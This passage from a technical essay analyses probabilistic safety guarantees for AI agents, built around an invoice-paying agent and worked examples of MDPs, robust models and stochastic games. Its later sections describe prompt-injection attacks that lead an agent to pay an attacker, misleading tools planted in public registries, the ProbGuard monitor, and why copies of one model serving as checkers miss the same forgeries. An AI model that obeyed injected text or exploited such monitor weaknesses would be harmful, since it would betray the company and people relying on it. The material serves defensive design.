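Fixing the policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a process in which every state has a known probability for each next state. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a fail state from state s. It is 1 in a fail state and 0 in any state from which no path leads to one. In every other state it is the average of the values of the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

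x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s′)

A new policy, D, tries the keyed payment once and makes a plain payment if that fails. The risk of paying twice is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 before the first attempt, and rises to 0.001 if that attempt fails. Policy D therefore needs at most two requests, never hands an invoice over, and is a tenth as likely as policy B to pay twice.

A loop puts the unknown on both sides of the equation. Suppose the bank sometimes loses a key, so that a keyed payment pays twice with probability 0.0001, pays once with probability 0.8999 and fails with probability 0.1. If x is the probability that policy A eventually pays twice, then x = 0.0001 + 0.1x, so x = 0.000111. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses an older method that gives the same answer by multiplying the average number of visits to each state by the chance of paying twice on each visit. Policy A makes 1.11 requests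 on average, and 1.11 × 0.0001 = 0.000111. Counting only the visits in the first d steps gives the probability of paying twice within d steps.

To find the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, a program starts with the value 1 in the fail states and 0 everywhere else, and repeats the update

V(s) ← minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

This update is the same as the one for play against an opponent, except that it takes the average over outcomes instead of the maximum. The change matters most when every way of paying carries some risk, as with the bank that loses keys.

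| What the agent does in "open" | Value against an opponent | Probability of paying twice |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the keyed payment | 1 | 0.000111 |
| Plain payment | 1 | 0.001 |
| Hand over | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent, both ways of paying get the value 1, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. With probabilities, one is nine times as risky as the other. Handing over is still the least risky action, so a program that only minimises risk will never pay anything. The designer has to either add a goal requirement or remove handing over from the list of actions. With handing over removed, the minimum probability of failure is 0.000111.

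Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that for many objectives a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, and that a program can solve reachability problems like this one in polynomial time. They also list several refinements that address the accuracy of the repeated update. The update's values start at 0 and rise towards the answer, so stopping too soon underestimates the risk. Interval iteration avoids this by computing a second set of values that falls towards the answer from above.

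When a language model chooses the actions, the agent's own choices are random too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason such agents need probabilistic guarantees. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to check a language model's policy by combining it with an MDP and giving the resulting chain to Storm, a program that computes the exact probability that a requirement is met. If the choices are random, each action's outcomes are weighted by how often the model picks that action. Suppose the model is meant to follow policy A with the original keyed payment, which never pays twice, but picks the plain payment 2% of the time. Then the probability x of paying an invoice twice satisfies x = 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.1 × x, so the agent pays about one invoice in 45,000 twice. A strict prohibition would reject this agent,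 and probably any agent that samples its actions from a language model without a filter.

### Choose what the limit covers

A limit such as "at most 0.001" means little unless the designer specifies whether it applies to each request, each invoice or a batch of invoices. With the bank that loses keys, policy A's risk is 0.0001 per request, 0.000111 per invoice and 0.105 over 1,000 invoices.

If each invoice fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n invoices is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For policy B and 1,000 invoices, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63.2%. A 1% limit over 1,000 invoices requires (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99, so p can be at most about 1 in 100,000.

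| Risk per invoice | Over 100 invoices | Over 1,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

If the agent runs forever, any fixed risk per invoice makes a failure eventually certain. A limit on a whole deployment therefore needs a horizon, such as a number of invoices or a date after which the company reviews the agent. For example, the PCTL formula P≤0.01 [F≤1000 fail] limits the probability of reaching a fail state within 1,000 steps to 1%.

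The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose policy B's duplicates all come from the 1% of days when the bank's network is faulty and each plain payment has a 10% chance of going through twice. The average is still 0.001 duplicates per invoice. But if the agent pays 1,000 invoices on one day, the chance of any duplicate is only about 1%, because no payment is duplicated on the other 99% of days. On a faulty day it makes about 100 duplicates. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves in general that when runs share hidden conditions, the chance that all of them succeed is at least what the independent formula gives, and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most what the formula gives. Retries therefore help less than the formula predicts, as with the bank outages.

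A designer who doesn't know how failures are related can add up their probabilities, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum. For example, 1,000 invoices with a 1 in 100,000 risk each have at most a 1% chance of any failure. The sum doesn't limit how many failures occur, so a company that could survive one duplicate but not a hundred on the same day needs a separate limit on the number of duplicates. Adding up the probabilities also doesn't help if an attacker can raise the individual risks or keep trying until an attempt works.

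A limit on the whole deployment also leaves the agent more freedom than the equivalent limit on each invoice. With the original keyed payment and a limit of 1 in 100,000 per invoice, the agent may make a plain payment only after two keyed payments have failed, because the risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001. With a limit of 1% over 1,000 invoices, it may pay ten invoices by plain payment at the first attempt, since 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and can save these payments for urgent invoices. The policy then has to depend on how many plain payments the agent has already made. But the ten suppliers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the per-invoice limit. Where the harm falls on someone other than the company, a limit per person seems better.

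### Where the probabilities come from

A designer usually estimates probabilities by counting outcomes in earlier runs, but these estimates are least reliable for rare outcomes. If 30 plain payments each went through exactly once, the observed duplicate rate is zero, and policy B would look perfectly safe.

A common correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one to the count of every possible outcome. After 30 clean payments, an action with two outcomes then gets an estimated duplicate rate of 1/32, or about 3%, which is thirty times the true rate in the example. The correction keeps the model from giving an unobserved outcome zero probability, but with so few runs the estimate depends more on the added counts than on the bank's actual behavior. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 directly would take about 300,000 test invoices without a duplicate.

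The states are another source of error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that turns records of an agent's runs into a Markov chain. It groups similar steps into states, using features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step was a retry, and then counts the transitions between them. A Markov chain assumes that only the current state matters for what comes next, so the program tests whether also using the previous state would better predict the next step. It also compares how long successful runs took with how long they should take according to the chain.

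The check on run length rejected none of the 15 artificial sets of runs in which the previous state mattered, while the check on the previous state rejected all 15. A chain can therefore reproduce the timing of an agent's successes and still be wrong about the agent's behavior from step to step. When the program fitted chains to half of the runs from seven simulated agents and predicted the success curves of the other half, its largest error was 5.3 percentage points. That error is small enough to tell a good agent from a poor one, but thousands of times larger than a limit of 1 in 100,000. The program has not yet been tested on full records from real agent benchmarks.

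Even a perfect estimate can become outdated. Suppose a software update at the bank raises the duplicate rate of plain payments from 0.001 to 0.01. The agent that saved ten plain payments for urgent invoices now has a 9.6% chance of a duplicate instead of 1%, although its policy hasn't changed. The same can happen when a company replaces the language model behind the agent, or when suppliers start sending a different kind of invoice.

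### Let an opponent pick within a range

A designer who can't justify an exact probability may still be able to justify a range. In a robust MDP, each action has a set of possible outcome probabilities, and an opponent called nature chooses the ones that are worst for the agent. In an interval MDP, a lower and an upper limit on each outcome's probability define this set. Suilen and colleagues give sampling error as a main reason to use such models, since probabilities estimated from data have a margin of error.

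The update for the lowest risk becomes

V(s) ← minₐ max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), with the maximum over all permitted probabilities P

The calculation still averages over outcomes, as in an ordinary MDP, but nature chooses the probabilities from within their allowed ranges. If every range is a single number, this is the ordinary calculation. As the ranges widen towards [0, 1], it approaches the calculation for a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes directly.

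For intervals, the worst weights are easy to find. The program gives every outcome its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. Suppose the designer can establish only these ranges for the bank that loses keys.

| Outcome of a keyed payment | Estimate | Range | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid twice | 0.0001 | 0.00005 to 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
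| open | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| paid | 0.8999 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.7995 |

The worst case gives "paid twice" its highest allowed probability, then gives "open" as much of the remainder as its own limit allows, because an open invoice will face the same risk again. "Paid" gets what is left. For policy A, the worst-case probability x of paying an invoice twice satisfies x = 0.0005 + 0.2x, so x is 0.000625, more than five times the original estimate. On this evidence, the company can promise a limit of 1 in 1,000 per invoice, but not 1 in 10,000.

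In a model with loops, nature may have to keep one set of probabilities or may be allowed to change them at every visit. Suilen and colleagues report that this choice doesn't affect the result if the ranges for different actions are independent of one another and both sides use policies without memory. But the ranges may be dependent, for example when one outage affects both the keyed payment and the bank's website. Evaluating a policy with dependencies of this general kind can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. The designer can ignore the dependence and let nature choose from each range separately. The result then won't understate the risk of failure, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

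Another kind of robust MDP has a short list of complete environments, such as "normal day" and "outage day", and nature picks one at the start. The best policy may then need memory, because the agent learns from each failure which environment it is more likely to be in. This model fits the invoice agent well, since three failures on the same day make an outage almost certain.

None of these models protects against an outcome the designer forgot. The standard interval methods require every listed outcome to have a lower probability limit above zero and every other outcome to have a probability of exactly zero. They therefore allow for a higher probability of a duplicate only if the designer listed duplicates as a possible outcome.

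### An alarm that predicts failure

A learned chain can also be used to detect trouble while the agent is running. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that estimates at each step the probability that the run will remain safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, the expert might ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than permitted. Each combination of answers is one state. The system records some runs and counts the transitions between states. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that transition gets a probability of 16.9%. A model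 checker then uses these probabilities to compute the probability of staying safe from each state. The monitor can store the results and look them up. Lookups took under 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it reason again.

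| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent finished only one task in ten. When the monitor warned the agent instead, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did when stopped at a threshold of 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. With warnings, 14.1% of runs were still unsafe, even though the monitor intervened whenever it predicted a risk above 10%. The threshold determines when the monitor intervenes, but whether the run then stays safe depends on how the agent responds to the warning.

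In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, one of them a hundredth of a second before. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.7 seconds, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, where alarms could no longer distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

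Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks. The experiments show that a rough model can be useful as an alarm, but they do not establish a limit on the probability of failure. Even the larger samples would leave a margin far too wide for a limit of 1%. Wang and colleagues add that the calculation assumes the chosen states are adequate. More runs will not reveal a danger that depends on something the yes-or-no questions leave out.

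### Certificates for choosing tools

Running the whole system many times and counting successes can bound a probability without any model of the states. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents LLMCert-T, a method that does this for agents that choose tools from a public registry, where anyone can publish a tool and write its description.

In the main experiment, a search program picked 10 candidates from a pool of about 300 tools, and a language model chose one of them. In each of ten rounds, another language model invented five misleading tools, taking into account the agent's previous choice. A trial counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. From 1,000 trials, the researchers computed a 95% confidence upper bound on the true success rate.

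Without the added tools, the four models tested chose a suitable tool for 71% to 77% of requests. With added tools that merely looked more official or more recent, the upper bound on this rate fell to about 20%. When asked to book a meeting room, the agent chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", which could not book anything, in nine rounds out of ten. Ensuring that the right tool was always among the candidates raised the bound only to 43%. All four models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

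The certificate is an upper bound on success, so it can prove that a system is unreliable but not that it is reliable. To show reliability before deployment, a company needs a lower bound, which it can compute from the same kind of trials. Either bound holds only for the kind of misleading tools that the test generated, so someone has to repeat the test when the pool changes. Yeon and colleagues suggest first running a quick check of whether the lists of candidates have changed much, and repeating the full test only if they have.

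Failures in the ten rounds were not independent. In a smaller test with one round of misleading tools, the main model chose correctly 48% of the time. If the ten rounds were independent, it would choose correctly in all of them in less than 0.1% of trials, but it did so in about 18%. Some requests are probably easy for the model in every round, and others hard in every round.

The results with retries are consistent with this. In tests with one round of official-looking tools, the upper bound on the success rate was 50% without a retry and 57% with one. It rose to 63% when the retry excluded the tool that had just failed, and to 70% with two retries in which the agent could see what had gone wrong. If attempts were independent, a single retry would have raised a 50% success rate to 75%.

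These gains count only where a wrong choice does no harm. Yeon and colleagues count a retry as a success only if no unsafe action came before it, and for irreversible actions they keep the original rule that the first wrong choice is a failure. The invoice agent can try another tool if its first choice is useless for looking up a supplier's address, but if it picks a fraudulent payment tool, the money is gone before it can retry, so the company has to base its limit on the success rate of the first attempt.

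### Verify a neural policy

Counting trials treats the agent as a black box. If the policy is a small neural network and the designer has a model of the environment, a program can instead prove a limit on the probability of failure for every permitted starting state at once. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) does this for models in which chance decides some outcomes and an opponent decides the rest. A policy passes if the probability of failure stays within the limit from every permitted starting state, whatever the opponent does.

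There are too many states to list, so the program merges them into groups, using conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. Merging gives the opponent extra options, because a path may enter a group at one state and leave it from another. The computed risk can therefore be too high but never too low. If it is within the limit, the policy passes. If not, the program checks whether the violation is real. If the violation isn't real, the program splits the groups that caused it and starts again.

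A single path to a fail state violates a strict prohibition, whereas a violation of a probability limit is a set of paths, all possible from the same starting state, whose probabilities together exceed the limit. Some of these sets had more than 10,000 paths in the experiments, which is one reason checking a limit takes longer than checking a prohibition.

The 32 test cases involved stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, with networks of two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. In 16 of them, the program narrowed the worst-case risk, over all opponents and permitted starting states, to a range of at most five percentage points within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. With four blocks and the smallest network, it took 18 seconds to place the risk between 37% and 41%. With a network of 64 units per layer, it took about two hours and placed the risk between 17% and 19%. In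 ten of the remaining cases, it narrowed the risk only to between 10% and 100%. Only one of the general-purpose model checkers solved any case, and it solved one.

The lowest upper limit that the program proved for this worst-case risk was 19%. For several policies, it showed that the probability of failure exceeds 95% from at least one permitted starting state if the opponent makes the worst choices. These results are useful to have before using a policy, but the networks are tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters. Nobody can yet replace trials with this kind of proof for an agent built on such a model.

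### Is a small probability worth trusting?

The best argument for a probabilistic guarantee is that it permits useful action when every action carries some risk. With the bank that loses keys, a strict prohibition on duplicates means the agent is never allowed to pay. It can only hand invoices to people, who also make mistakes, but their mistakes don't count as violations because they are outside the model. A limit of 1 in 1,000 lets the agent repeat keyed payments, and a limit of 1 in 5,000 still allows this but rules out a plain payment as the first attempt.

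However, a very small estimate of the failure probability may mostly reflect the designer's confidence in the model. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important and the true risk is 1 in 10. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the calculated risk to 1 in a million would barely change this. Once the calculated risk is much smaller than the risk from a wrong model, the designer gains more by checking the model than by improving the policy.

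This argument only partly supports strict guarantees, because they depend on the model too. If the designer doesn't know that the bank discards keys after a day, a proof that duplicates are impossible is just as wrong. But a probabilistic guarantee can also fail because its probabilities are wrong. Using ranges of probabilities reduces that risk, but doesn't add outcomes missing from the model.

The company can also compare the prediction with what happens. If the model predicts that the agent will pay one invoice in 10,000 twice, and the agent makes five duplicate payments in the first 1,000, the model is almost certainly wrong. Rare failures take a long time to check this way, and the company discovers a mistake only after some of the harm has occurred. That is tolerable if the bank will refund the duplicates. If a single failure would be irreversible and very harmful, a designer has good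 reason to choose an action that cannot lead to that failure, if the model contains one, even if the agent then does less useful work.

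## Combine the guarantees when tools, users and other agents act together

When an agent faces several sources of uncertainty, it is better to make a separate assumption about each. To process one invoice, for example, an agent may have to call a bank's server, ask the supplier a question and read an attachment that a stranger wrote. If the designer treats all three as adversaries, no policy can guarantee payment, because the bank could reject every request. If the designer models all three as random, fraud has a fixed probability, even though a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again.

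### What to assume about each source

Whether a source's behaviour changes with the policy helps determine how to model it. Suppose the company lets the agent pay invoices below $500 without approval. The bank's failure rate will stay the same, so it is reasonable to model the bank as probabilistic. But the share of invoices for $490 may rise, which would mean that some senders are adapting to the rule, as an adversary would. Fairness is a suitable assumption for a source whose failure rate is unknown but which somebody has a reason to keep repairing.

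For a prohibition, assuming fairness gives the same result as assuming an opponent, so the designer only has to choose between an opponent and chance. For a goal, all three assumptions can give different results.

| Source | Starting assumption | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | chance with good statistics, otherwise fairness | a permanent cause, or errors that someone profits from |
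| Ordinary users | chance for mistakes, an opponent for missing replies | requests that cluster just inside the limits of a rule |
| Text from strangers | an opponent | proof of who wrote it, but never anything the text says about itself |
| Other AI agents | an opponent wherever interests conflict, chance where the company has tested them | a new model behind the agent, or contact with text from strangers |
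| The model's own sampling | chance, with a separate rate for each state | a rate that rises when a rule blocks the task |

A company can count tool errors, and the bank gains nothing from them. But an attacker may be able to cause errors, for example by flooding the server with requests.

Users' typing mistakes behave much like chance, but their silence can be permanent. For example, someone who has left the supplier's company will never answer, however often the agent asks. The model should therefore treat silence as adversarial and allow for a reply that never comes, even though the user means no harm.

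The outcome of one action may depend on several sources of nondeterminism. For example, a payment can fail because of a fault at the bank or because an attacker blocked it. The designer can split such an action into two steps. First the attacker chooses whether to block the request. If it gets through, the bank executes it with some probability.

### Mark each action as fair or unfair

*Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) introduced Dual FOND planning, a simple way to mix assumptions. The designer marks each action as fair or unfair. A policy is a solution if it reaches the goal on every run in which the fair actions behave fairly, whatever outcomes the unfair actions have.

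In Geffner and Geffner's example, an agent has to cross from the left column of a three-row grid to the right column, where an adversary tries to block it. The agent can move up or down but can't control whether it moves zero, one or two cells, and it can cross only if the opposite cell is empty. The adversary moves at most one cell per turn. Under their policy, the agent moves up and down until it is two rows away from the adversary, then crosses. Taken literally, this rule fails against an adversary that never leaves the middle row, because no cell is two rows from the middle. If the two sides take turns, the agent can succeed by crossing as soon as it finds the opposite cell empty.

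The corrected policy relies on fairness only for the agent's own movements, so that the agent eventually moves two cells. A strong planner would find no policy, because the agent might never move that far. A planner that treats everything as fair would accept the corrected policy, but it would also accept a policy that waits for the adversary to step aside.

To check a policy, we can try to give every state it can reach a whole number, with 0 for goal states. At least one outcome of each fair action must have a lower number than the current state, and all outcomes of each unfair action must have lower numbers. The policy is a solution exactly when such a numbering exists.

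Suppose an invoice arrives with a bank account that differs from the one on file. In this new state, "account in doubt", the agent can email the supplier or ask a colleague who can always settle the question. Either one's answer moves the invoice to "open". If the supplier doesn't answer, the invoice stays in "account in doubt". The designer marks the keyed payment as fair and the email as unfair.

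- "Paid" gets 0.
- "Open" gets 1, because the keyed payment is fair and one of its outcomes is "paid".
- "Account in doubt" gets 2 if the agent asks the colleague. If the agent sends the email instead, the state can't get a number, because one outcome is the same state again.

The planner therefore asks the colleague and then repeats the keyed payment. A strong planner would reject this policy because the payment might always fail, and a strong-cyclic planner might email the supplier forever. Marking the plain payment as fair wouldn't make it acceptable, because the planner can't assign a number to "paid twice".

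Geffner and Geffner's planner translates the problem into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The formula for strong planning requires all next states to be closer to the goal, while the one for strong-cyclic planning requires this of at least one and is otherwise the same. In Dual FOND planning, the mark on each action determines which requirement applies. Geffner and Geffner tested this on the crossing problem with grids of up to ten rows.

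### Make fairness depend on what else the agent does

Sometimes an action is fair only while the agent refrains from another action. For example, an agent might pay invoices from a queue and also import new ones, while its model records only whether the queue is empty. Each payment may or may not empty the queue. If the agent keeps paying and eventually stops importing, the queue must become empty at some point, but it may never be empty if the agent imports a new invoice after every payment.

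Rodriguez and colleagues write such an assumption as A/B, where A and B are sets of actions. It means the actions in A are fair on any run where the agent takes the actions in B only finitely often. If B is empty, the actions in A are always fair, so Dual FOND planning is a special case. For the queue, the assumption is pay/import.

The idea comes from qualitative numerical planning, in which actions raise or lower a quantity by unknown amounts and the model records only whether it is zero. In *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022) point out that the idea also requires the decreases not to shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that pays half of the remaining debt each time never clears it.

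They show the effect of these assumptions on a domain with four states: s₀, s₁, s₂ and the goal g. Action a leads from s₀ to s₁ or s₂, and action b leads from either of these to s₀ or g. For example, a could be logging in, which connects the agent to one of two servers, and b could be submitting a payment, which either succeeds or ends the session. Only one action is available in each state, so there is only one policy, and whether that policy succeeds depends on the assumptions.

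| Assumptions | In words | Succeeds? |
|---|---|---|
| none | Neither action is fair. | no |
| a | Only logging in is fair. | no |
| b | Only submitting is fair. | yes |
| a, b | Both are fair. | yes |
| a/b | Logging in is fair if submissions eventually stop. | no |
| a, b/a | Logging in is fair, and submitting is fair if log-ins eventually stop. | no |
| b, a/b | Submitting is fair, and logging in is fair if submissions eventually stop. | yes |
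| a/b, b/a | Each is fair if the other eventually stops. | no |

Any run that misses the goal alternates forever between logging in and submitting. Because neither action stops, the conditional assumptions never apply, so the policy succeeds exactly when submitting is unconditionally fair. It doesn't matter whether logging in is fair, since the agent can reach the goal from either server.

The assumption b/a could easily appear in a real specification, for example as "payments go through eventually, provided the agent stops reconnecting". In this domain every failed payment forces the agent to reconnect, so the proviso never holds. If an engineer left it out as a detail, the check would approve a policy that may never pay.

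A program can check a policy by marking states backwards from the goal. If the action in a state is fair, the program marks the state once one outcome is marked. Otherwise, it marks the state only once all outcomes are marked. An action covered by A/B counts as fair in a state if every loop through that state that uses an action from B also contains a marked state, because the agent can't follow a loop with a marked state forever. Under b alone, the program marks s₁ and s₂, then s₀. Under b/a, the loop from s₁ through s₀ and back includes a log-in and no marked state, so submitting doesn't count as fair. The program therefore marks only the goal, and the policy fails.

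Rodriguez and colleagues built a planner that uses this test. It solved one 48-state problem that mixes the different kinds of assumption in 0.11 seconds, while Strix, a general program for temporal-logic requirements, found no answer in half an hour. But the planner lists every state, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. In one family of problems, it solved a case with 512 states in 47 seconds and ran out of memory at 1,024. The 2022 paper adds two planners that handle larger problems but may miss a policy that exists. For now, the method suits a small model of the part of an agent's work where the assumptions interact.

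### Put chance and an opponent in one model

Fair and unfair labels lead to a yes-or-no verdict. If the company accepts some risk, it needs a stochastic game, which has three kinds of states. The agent chooses what happens next in some, the opponent chooses in others, and chance decides in the rest. The value of a state is the highest probability of meeting the requirement that the agent can secure against the worst opponent:

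V(s) = the highest V(s′), if the agent chooses
V(s) = the lowest V(s′), if the opponent chooses
V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · V(s′), if chance decides

A program repeats these updates as it does for an MDP, which is the special case without an opponent.

Suppose the invoice agent reads the supplier's latest message before every payment attempt, and an attacker can write that message. A malicious message has a 2% chance of making the agent pay the attacker, which is a fail state. Otherwise the agent makes the original keyed payment, which fails 10% of the time.

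Each failed payment sends the agent back to read another message. If chance decides whether the payment fails, the probability x that policy A ever pays the attacker satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × x, so x is about 2.2%. If the attacker can also block the bank's replies, it can make every payment fail, and the equation becomes x = 0.02 + 0.98x, whose only solution is x = 1.

| Probability of paying the attacker | Chance decides whether payments fail | The attacker decides |
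|---|---|---|
| Policy A, unlimited attempts | 2.2% | 100% |
| Policy C, at most three attempts | 2.2% | 5.9% |

The limit on attempts hardly changes the risk when failures are random, but it reduces a certain loss to a small risk when an attacker controls them. The company couldn't discover this from its records of ordinary days, when nobody was blocking the bank.

The agent can reduce the risk further by reading the message once and reusing what it learned on every retry. The attacker then has only one opportunity, and the risk is 2% in all four cases. If the agent must read the message and try to pay at least once, the value for the requirement "never pay the attacker" is therefore 98%.

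### What an attacker gains from trying again

Retrying helps an attacker for the same reason it helps an agent that needs to succeed only once. The formula for the risk over many invoices, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the attacker's chance of at least one success in n independent attempts. With p = 2%, this chance is 18.3% after 10 attempts and 86.7% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows without limit.

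A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text an agent reads. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives the attacker's success rate after one attempt and after many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report similar figures for older models. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

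| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, mixed tasks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5% after 200 | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |

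Only rows from the same kind of test are comparable. Even the mixed-task comparison is inexact, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through public services that may include them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary from September 2026, reports a further improvement in newer models.

Every observed rate is lower than the formula predicts, so the attempts were not independent. In the extreme case, the attack would always succeed on 2% of tasks and never on the rest, so the rate would stay at 2% however many times the attacker tried. The models in the table are somewhere between this extreme and independence.

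In the coding test for Opus 5, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, and none did in the other 27. An attacker who knows which scenarios are weak will use those. An average over scenarios assumes they are chosen at random, so a company that expects attackers needs the attack success rate for its weakest scenario. Attack success also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks eventually succeeded in most graphical-interface scenarios.

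Anthropic describes its test attacker as unusually strong, because real attackers risk detection with every attempt and seldom know the details of the system. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 2%, and the company notices each failed attempt with probability 10% and then shuts the attacker out for good. The probability x that the attacker ever succeeds satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × x, so x is 17%. If the company notices half of the failed attempts, x falls to 3.9%. But an attacker who can return under a new name gets the same chance again each time.

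To make such calculations, a company needs success rates for more than one attempt. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by spring 2026, and only Anthropic showed how success rises with the number of attempts.

Safeguards can reduce the rates considerably. In Anthropic's browser tests, 3.7% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without additional safeguards, and none of 1,290 succeeded with one filter on the incoming text and another on the agent's actions. This is strong evidence that the filters stop those attacks, but a better attacker may still succeed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) makes this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. This is a reason to prevent the invoice agent from paying any account that a person has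 not approved, whatever text it has read.

### Other agents are seldom pure opponents or partners

The supplier may also use an AI agent, which sends invoices and answers questions. The supplier wants the invoice agent to pay, so its own agent is a partner in getting the payment made. But the supplier may also want a higher price, and it has little reason to report that the company has paid twice. The designer should therefore choose an assumption about the supplier's agent for each requirement, rather than a single assumption for all of them.

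Treating the supplier's agent as an opponent is the cautious choice for a prohibition such as "never pay more than the agreed price". It is too pessimistic for the goal of paying the invoice, because an opponent would never send the details needed for payment. If the company instead assumes full cooperation, the policy may work only if the other agent always makes the most helpful choice. A best-effort policy partly avoids this problem because it uses any help that arrives but doesn't depend on it. If the company has observed the other agent for long enough, it can also assign probabilities to that agent's choices, until the supplier changes the agent's model or instructions.

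An agent inside the company can also become unreliable through what it reads. Suppose one agent summarises incoming emails and another pays invoices based on the summaries. The paying agent never reads the emails, but an attacker can still influence it through the summaries. An assumption about a source has to extend to everything that source can influence, so the summaries need the same caution as the emails. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a relative weakness of Claude Mythos 5.1 is its readiness to accept claims of authorization it can't verify. A model with this weakness might act on a forged approval that a colleague's agent had passed on without detecting the forgery.

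### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

A company might have three copies of a model check every request to change a bank account and reject the request if any copy flags it. If each copy misses 2% of forged requests, and the copies err independently, all three miss a forgery with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

But the copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose they all detect the same 90% of forgeries every time, and each independently misses one in five of the remaining, difficult ones. Each copy still misses 2% of forgeries on average, but all three miss a forgery with probability 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008, a hundred times the first estimate. A forger who learns to send only difficult forgeries succeeds with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, a thousand times the first estimate.

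The system card for Opus 5 measures this effect, because every attempt is a new run of the same model. In tests where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. So once an attack on one copy has succeeded, an attack on another copy in the same scenario is about fourteen times as likely to succeed as the average suggests. In the coding test, the same calculation gives a factor of at least three.

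These factors are rough. The computer-use figure comes from a single weak scenario, and because the attacks varied between attempts, part of the clustering may reflect the attacks rather than the model. Still, if the errors had been independent, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

Using different models may help less than a company hopes, because some models share weaknesses. For the mixed-task benchmark, the testers selected 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Because of this selection, the benchmark can't show how common shared weaknesses are.

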